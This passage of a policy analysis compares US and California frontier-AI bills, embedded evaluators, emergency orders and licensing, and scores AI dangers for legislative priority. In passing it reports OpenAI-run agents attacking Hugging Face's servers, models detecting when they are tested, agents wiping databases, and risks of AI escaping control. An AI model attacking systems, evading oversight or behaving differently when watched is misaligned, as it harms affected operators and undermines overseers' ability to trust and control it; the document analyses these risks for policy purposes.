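METR's first reports gave the public information that the companies' own reports had not. METR's August investigation at OpenAI produced the best figures on how many agents attacked Hugging Face and what they were trying to achieve. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the company's acceleration.

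Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence from the published report. A statute could let a company redact parts of the public report while the regulator receives the full version.

A statute would also make access permanent. METR works at both companies by agreement, so either company could decline to renew. Schiff (2026) argues for such a law in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and saying they should be required everywhere. His bill leaves the testing to independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act would go further and embed government evaluators, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

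Recruiting evaluators would be harder than paying for them. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $15 million, or $3 million per company, which is 0.006% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. But the regulator would have to find 30 people who understand frontier training, don't own shares in a developer and won't soon leave to work for one. Congress lets bank regulators pay more than the normal federal scale, and it could let an AI regulator do the same.

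### What bank supervision can teach

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. Banks fund the agency through fees, much as AI companies would pay their auditors, but a bank can't pick a more lenient examiner.

An American mortgage lender could once choose a more lenient regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest, changed its type of charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency. Self-certified AI auditors would have the same incentive to be lenient.

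Access doesn't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. An AI regulator that receives excellent reports from embedded evaluators could fail in the same way.

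The analogy fails on measurement because examiners can compare a bank's capital with a fixed ratio, while nobody has an equivalent number for the safety of a model. Loans also don't change when an examiner looks at them, whereas AI models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. METR, unlike the agency bank examiners work for, can't give orders.

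### Binding safety standards

Under a binding standard, the government decides what is safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups told Senate leaders in September that binding standards were part of the minimum they expected from a federal law. SAFE would include such standards, but FRONTIER would not. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three congressional bills.

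King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defends having verifiers judge whether each company's framework is adequate, instead of setting detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a blunter reason for relying on private verifiers instead of government testing: the necessary tests don't exist yet.

That is a serious objection to a standard such as "no model may be capable of deceiving its developer," which nobody could reliably check. It applies much less to rules on how companies work. A standard could forbid running agents without their usual safeguards unless a live monitor can cut them off. OpenAI's July tests had no such monitor, and an inspector could check for one in an afternoon. Legislators can therefore start with standards for containment and the security of model weights, and let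 an agency add limits on the models themselves as testing improves.

### Emergency orders

An emergency order lets officials stop a particular model quickly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, describes how the US Commerce Department improvised one, using an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Companies that distrust the government have reason to prefer a law written for such orders, since it can state the grounds for an order and guarantee a hearing.

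Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

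Officials could hardly have met that test in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so officials would have had to prove that something far worse was about to happen. They would also have needed time, because an evaluator could take 72 hours to report the danger and the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court. The agents went from rebuilding their message board to running commands on Hugging Face's servers in about three days.

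According to Hashim, the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which is backing AB 1, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

Suppose a two-week halt would cost a developer and its customers $500 million, and the feared accident would cost $10 billion. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 5 percentage points. A judge who looked mainly at the cost of the halt might refuse it even if it lowered that chance by 20 points.

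Anthropic has good reason to want judges involved, given how the Defense Department treated it after their contract dispute. But judicial review could come after a model is halted. Officials could halt a model immediately for 14 days, and the order would then lapse unless a judge had extended it. This would protect the public without delay and still give the company a hearing. The order would accomplish little, however, if the company had no reliable way to shut the model down, and it would not stop people from running their own copies of an open-weight model.

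### Licensing before release

A license requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires officials to show that a model is dangerous. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

Licensing catches dangers nobody has noticed, because every covered model goes through review. It also delays every harmless model that is covered. If developers release 20 covered models a year and each review takes 30 days, the public loses 600 model-days of access a year, perhaps to stop one bad release. The delay can be justified for models that could help build a biological weapon, especially if the developer wants to publish the weights, but not for a small update to a coding assistant. Licensing is also the power that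 officials could most easily misuse against a company they dislike.

Legislators may assume that a license covers more than it does because it is a strong power. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, so a license that applied only at release would have had no effect. A weaker power that covers internal use, such as an embedded evaluator's right to see test logs, would have been more likely to help.

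### The five texts compared

The table shows how the texts combine these powers. FRONTIER's entries on verifiers and blocking are based on its July version. Where a text has no reported start date, the table gives the step that must happen before it can start.

| | Who tests | Internal use | Who can block a model, and on what ground | Start | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Covered before use begins | Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | States may go further |
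| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval applies to release | Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | After the regulator is running | Stronger state laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Indirectly, through ongoing checks on the company | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | After the department licenses verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
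| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified evaluators, whom companies may pay | Indirectly, through periodic checks on the company | Federal court, for imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | After evaluators register | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state | Covered before use begins | State emergency services office, if the risk is too high | January 2028 by default | Exposed to federal preemption |

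SAFE would grant the widest powers. It would also make developers liable for some harm their models do to third parties and let officials limit the pace of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, promises civil penalties, and emergency powers only for "a serious and immediate danger." SAFE is the only one of the three congressional bills with sponsors from both parties, although Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

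AB 1 may have a better chance of becoming law soon, because the speaker of the California Assembly is a co-author and the state's attorney general is a sponsor. Mowshowitz, who has read the bill, strongly endorses it on the assumption that legislators will fix its technical problems, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. AB 1's emergency orders could suspend training as well as use and release, which no other text in the table clearly allows.

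Anthropic's draft is better in places than the table suggests. Hashim, otherwise very critical, credits it with good security provisions and with ways to handle containment failures and automated research, which he considers improvements on FRONTIER. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised changes after the leak. The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough."

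### Who may go further than Congress

The last column of the table has changed quickly. In June OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism." A bipartisan House draft from the same week would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said that the draft could displace all three of those state laws. A Senate draft in September combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger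 state laws.

The usual argument for federal preemption is that a company shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different regulators. So far the state laws on frontier models are similar enough that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one. The burden would grow if states such as California and New York each assigned their own evaluators and could halt a model on different grounds. A single strong federal regulator would then be cheaper and probably better staffed.

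Preemption is much harder to defend when the federal rule is weak or can't change. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

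Congress could avoid most of this by preempting each state duty only when the federal replacement takes effect in practice. A state's audit duty, for example, would end on the day federal audits began. A law that overrode the states immediately but delayed its own duties for 18 months would leave companies with fewer obligations during that time than they have today.

### The cost of an 18-month delay

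Most of SAFE's duties would begin 18 months after enactment. Anthropic released version 5 of its leading models in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, or about one every 11 weeks. At that rate, it would release about seven more versions in those 18 months.

If Congress had passed SAFE in June 2025, when Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Opus 4, most of its duties would not start until December 2026. The Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for accelerated research would all have happened before then. The regulator could have used its emergency powers in July, but without evaluators inside OpenAI it would probably have learned of the Hugging Face attack when everyone else did.

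The actual wait will be longer. A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If SAFE became law in mid-2027, most of its duties would begin around the start of 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might fully automate AI research in 2027, according to Hashim. Even if that happened a year later, the standards would arrive afterward.

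A new agency needs time to hire staff, consult companies and write rules that will survive in court, and an earlier Senate bill shows the risk of allowing too little. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the bill would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply. If the bill had passed when senators introduced it in September 2025, the program would have been due by the end of that December. With so little time to prepare, the department might have approved every model or delayed them all.

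But some duties need less preparation than others. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and emergency orders could start within weeks, because they need only an office to receive reports and someone authorized to act. Embedded evaluators could start within a few months at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have some. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Only standards and licensing need most of the 18 months. Congress could also require developers to keep their test logs and safety records from the day the law passes, so that the first government evaluators can see what happened before they arrived.

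## Putting the areas in order

Legislators who have settled on criteria, thresholds and powers still have to choose where to start. Several organizations have published priority lists, and comparing five of them shows which dangers appear on nearly all the lists and which depend on who wrote the list.

### Five published lists

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), has the most official standing. Signatories must always assess four risks and look for others, such as harm to public mental health and concentration of power. They must also consider how fast a risk could materialize, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance.

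Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a similar list in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let the government block a model only over those four. He addresses autonomous weapons, state power and job losses separately, through proposals such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

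The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, looked for dangers that rival governments both worry about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarizes its list: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The group inferred these shared concerns from laws, official guidance and draft bills in several countries. The United States and China haven't signed the list. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, the group's cyber category includes AI in nuclear early-warning systems, where having less time to decide could lead to a catastrophic mistake. None of the other four lists mentions that danger specifically.

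ARI's *Our Priorities* is much broader. It starts with current harms such as biased algorithms, election interference and disrupted labor markets, then covers national security, innovation and emerging risks. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* draws on a committee with members from research institutes, civil society and companies such as Microsoft and Apple. It begins with AI agents, partly because agents twice wiped entire databases in 2025, and leaves out weapons.

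| Danger | EU code | Amodei | Strategic Foresight Group | ARI | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Always assess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Always assess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control, including errant agents | Always assess | Yes | Yes | Liability for agents | Monitoring of agents |
| Automated research | Part of loss of control | Yes | Part of loss of control | No | No |
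| Companion chatbots | Mental health is an example | No | No | Notice that a chatbot isn't human | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Separate proposals | No | Defenses against robotic weapons | No |
| Concentration of power | An example | Separate proposals | No | No | No |
| Mass manipulation | Always assess | No | Yes | Deceptive election content | Trust in information |
| Job losses | No | Separate proposals | No | Yes | Yes |

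Agents or loss of control appear on all five lists, and biological misuse, cyberattacks and manipulation appear on four. Companion chatbots, autonomous weapons and concentration of power appear on only some. All five lists also call for developers to test, document or report on their systems.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Strategic Foresight Group compiled its list from existing policies, including European ones, so its overlap with the EU code is partly repetition. Each author also lists the areas they can influence. For example, there is little reason to cover armies in a code for model developers.

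### Scores for eight areas

The table below scores seven dangers, plus general oversight of developers, on the six criteria. A 5 always favors acting sooner, so a 5 for burden means the burden is light. Size is the total harm an area could plausibly cause over five years, and probability is the chance of harm on that scale. The gap scores are based on American law, including state law. The scores are illustrative, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point.

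| Area | Size | Probability | Speed and permanence | Gap in law | Share preventable | Light burden | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | A pandemic could kill millions, but few people want to start one, and DNA screening is fairly cheap |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Attacks are frequent but mostly repairable, and upgrades are expensive |
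| Errant agents | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Developers run the agents and can monitor them live |
| Automated research | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | No law limits it, but the proposed limits have loopholes and could help foreign rivals |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Some harm is very likely, but several state laws already address it |
| Autonomous weapons | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | The main American limits are the Defense Department's own, and one country can't bind the others |
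| Concentration of power | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Entrenched rulers are hard to remove, and the officials enforcing a rule may be the danger |
| General oversight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | One inspector can look into four areas but can't fix what they find |

General oversight addresses several dangers, so its first three scores are rounded averages for the four areas it would help with most: biological misuse, cyberattacks, errant agents and automated research. The row for errant agents covers break-ins like those of summer 2026, while the row for automated research covers the much larger danger of losing control of far more capable systems.

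Mass manipulation has no row in the table, although four of the five lists include it. A legislature that worries about elections should add one. Job losses call mostly for a different kind of law. Amodei proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and, if the losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support.

### Three ways to weight them

Adding up the scores would treat all six criteria as equally important, and few people think they are. Each weighting below counts one criterion four times, another twice and the other four once, so the highest possible total is 50.

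- **Worst case first** counts size four times and speed and permanence twice.
- **Present harm first** counts probability four times and size twice.
- **Readiness for law first** counts the preventable share four times and the light burden twice.

Biological misuse, for example, gets this total with the worst case first:

(4 × 5) + (2 × 5) + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 42

| Area | Worst case first | Present harm first | Readiness for law first |
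|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 42 (tied 1st) | 33 (tied 6th) | 35 (3rd) |
| Cyberattacks | 35 (6th) | 39 (tied 1st) | 31 (tied 4th) |
| Errant agents | 34 (7th) | 37 (3rd) | 38 (1st) |
| Automated research | 42 (tied 1st) | 36 (4th) | 30 (tied 6th) |
| Companion chatbots | 26 (8th) | 35 (5th) | 31 (tied 4th) |
| Autonomous weapons | 36 (5th) | 33 (tied 6th) | 29 (8th) |
| Concentration of power | 40 (3rd) | 32 (8th) | 30 (tied 6th) |
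| General oversight | 39 (4th) | 39 (tied 1st) | 36 (2nd) |

General oversight is the only area in the top four in every ranking. Autonomous weapons stay in the bottom half. Most of the other areas shift widely. Errant agents go from seventh to first, and concentration of power drops from third to last. Two legislators who agree on every score could therefore disagree about which area to regulate first.

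Small changes to the scores can also change the order, so differences of one or two points between totals mean very little. If biological misuse got a 3 for probability instead of a 2, it would rise from joint sixth to joint third when present harm comes first. If general oversight lost one point for size, it would fall from fourth to joint fifth when the worst case comes first.

A low-ranked area can also contain a high-ranked rule. Amodei's proposed ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons would barely affect national defense, and one legislature could enforce most of it. If it scored 4 for size, 1 for probability, 4 for permanence, 4 for the gap, 4 for the preventable share and 5 for burden, its total for readiness would be 39, ahead of all eight areas, even though autonomous weapons as a whole rank last. Legislators should use the areas to decide where to look and then score the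 actual bills.

Even people who care most about catastrophe should give readiness some weight, because a badly designed rule can waste the effort it demands. Amodei writes that when Anthropic sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A statute with these flaws would be much harder to change than a company's own list.

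### Present harms first

Some advocates want legislators to address the harm AI is already causing before the harm it is predicted to cause. ARI, which also wants rules for emerging risks, writes that government is "falling behind on addressing the current harms." People affected by current harms can describe what happened to them, and a regulator can measure whether a rule has helped.

The second weighting mostly reflects this view, and it ties cyberattacks with general oversight for first. But the scores may still give too little weight to slow harm to millions of people. If companion chatbots scored 4 for size instead of 2, they would tie for first as well.

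A weak chatbot rule is much easier to correct later than a missing rule on pathogens. Present harms also tend to have agencies and courts that already deal with them. This is a reason to put some present harms lower on a legislature's list, but not to leave them off, because people still go without help when an agency is slow or a court case takes years.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk from human-level AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and public services are slow to adopt new methods. This would leave time to adapt. They favor resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb and limit harm, over trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they say would concentrate power.

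Under this approach, regulators would mostly govern uses of AI. For example, a medical regulator would check diagnostic software, and a bank regulator would check lending software. This fits ARI's support for existing agencies in the fields they already oversee, although ARI also wants advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities.

Automated research would lose the most. Someone who thinks rapid self-improvement very unlikely might cut its probability score from 3 to 1 and its size score from 5 to 3. Its total would then fall to 32 under the worst-case-first weighting, putting it seventh, and it would come last under the other two weightings. Biological misuse and cyberattacks would lose much less, since DNA screening and software upgrades are resilience measures.

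Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, but a much weaker reason to expect it inside AI companies, which use new models for their own research before releasing them. Rules on how AI is used would mostly not cover those models. The argument for resilience is strongest where open-weight models make rules on developers ineffective, and a legislator can accept it there without accepting the forecast of slow progress.

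### No new rules for frontier developers

According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September and warned about China. He also said AI companies have a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying the leading companies don't need anyone's permission. President Trump has also resisted slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

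Sacks has a point that companies can slow down without permission. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed initial training of its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation."

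The objection about China applies mostly to automated research, since neither screening DNA orders nor requiring a crisis protocol for chatbots slows American research. Someone who accepts the objection could cut automated research's scores for preventable share and light burden to 1. It would then rank last for readiness, with 24 points, but would still tie for second in the ranking that puts the worst case first. Competition is therefore a reason to doubt that a rule would work, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

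Avoiding new statutes doesn't prevent the government from intervening, either. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials meant to supervise it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. People use the charge of regulatory capture to support two opposite conclusions about AI.

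Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and the many businesses with small custom models can't. In October he had objected to Anthropic's draft bill classing models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

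A rough calculation supports his concern about the threshold. The Nvidia H100, an advanced chip, performs around 4 × 10^14 operations a second at about 40% of its top speed.

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Adding a test based on revenue or research spending to the computation threshold would remove most of the problem. The test should not exempt every small model, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially open-weight ones.

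Others use the charge to argue for stronger rules that the industry doesn't write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more under existing law. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Representative Thomas Massie doubts that Congress can do better, since the industry also funds politicians.

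Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. He argues that many will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, and that they won't be independent if the company's backers match those salaries. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also argues that such monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it.

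General oversight's high place depends on companies not choosing or paying their own evaluators. If captured evaluators prevented almost nothing, the preventable share would fall from 3 to 1, and oversight would drop from second place to last for readiness.

A company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, so its support for the rule doesn't prove regulatory capture. Legislators can check whether the company helped set the threshold, whether it chooses its own inspector and whether a new competitor could afford to comply. They should apply the same checks to a company that lobbies against a rule.

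### A halt before anything else

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument for ranking superintelligence first is that if it could permanently take control from humanity, no success with chatbots or DNA screening would make up for it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman accept part of this reasoning, warning that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

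The scoring table can't represent this view fairly. A disaster that killed 1 million people and one that killed all 8 billion would both get a 5 for size, although the second would kill 8,000 times as many. Suppose that superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and a pandemic had a 5% chance of killing 10 million. The expected deaths would be 8 million from superintelligence and 500,000 from the pandemic. A supporter of a halt would put automated research first by a wide margin and might not rank the rest.

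But nobody knows whether 0.1% is far too high or far too low, and a halt is worthwhile only if it works. Amodei opposes a general pause but has said he would be open to one that was verifiable, truly global and included China, which he considers unlikely. In the meantime he wants to slow China down with export controls, better security at American companies and a crackdown on copying their models. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than a system for checking that neither is training a forbidden model.

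Supporters of a halt would need to know who has large numbers of chips and what they are doing with them. Several measures on other lists would help, such as ARI's proposals that large data centers report to the government and that cloud companies verify their customers. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to back general oversight early. They could fairly answer that oversight wouldn't be enough unless inspectors had the power to stop training.

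### What the public would put first

Polls show which rules voters might support, but they can't show which danger is greatest. The table uses results from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Words in quotation marks are answer options.

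| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast," "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% in favor |
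| Verasight, July 2026 | Should companies have to disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems? | 89% in favor |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% in favor |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Do rules drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies or mainly protect the public? | 43% companies, 9% public |

The questions without quotation marks are paraphrases. Wording matters a lot, because few people will object to "independent" standards or to blocking a "risky" system. Support might fall if a question mentioned higher prices or a delay to a useful product.

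Most of these questions also cover one thing at a time, so a person can support everything. The AP-NORC poll comes closest to a ranking because respondents rated several goals. Around 80% placed high importance on human control, and a similar share did so for protecting workers. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Leaders who oppose rules because of China therefore appeal to a goal that voters rate lower than human control, although voters could change their minds if China took the lead.

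Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That favors ranking biological misuse and cyberattacks above automated research. Support for a complete halt looks weaker, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to count one danger twice. Suppose someone gave errant agents a 5 for size because an agent might one day escape human control for good. In the ranking that puts the worst case first, agents would rise from seventh to joint first, alongside automated research, which already has a 5 for the same reason. One disaster would then account for two of the top three places. A legislator would also be double counting if they treated the high score for general oversight as evidence of an eighth danger,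 since that score comes largely from four of the other dangers.

News coverage is also a poor guide. Data centers featured prominently in the 2026 midterm campaigns, and they affect local power bills and land use. But Amodei reads the hostility toward them as largely an outlet for wider economic fears, which banning data centers would do little to resolve. DNA screening may prevent far more harm than such a ban, yet it gets much less attention.

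Some rankings leave out laws already in force. Companion chatbots get a 2 for the gap because California and New York have chatbot laws. A legislator in a state without one might give them a 5. That would move them from a tie for fourth to fourth alone in the readiness ranking, and from fifth to third when present harm comes first. It is also a mistake to count a law as protection before its main duties take effect, as with California's second chatbot statute.

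Finally, governments can regulate several areas at once, whatever their ranking. If a legislature passed one rule every six months, eight rules would take four years, but three committees each working at that pace could finish in 18 months. Congress could use its annual defense bill to require human approval for attacks on people while the Commerce Department wrote rules for DNA suppliers and the states enforced their chatbot laws. Few officials would work on all three.

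Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. It would build expertise that Congress lacks, but it could create a queue if every AI bill had to go through it. The order of the areas matters most when assigning people who understand how developers train frontier models, because there are very few to hire, and general oversight and the regulation of automated research and errant agents all require them.
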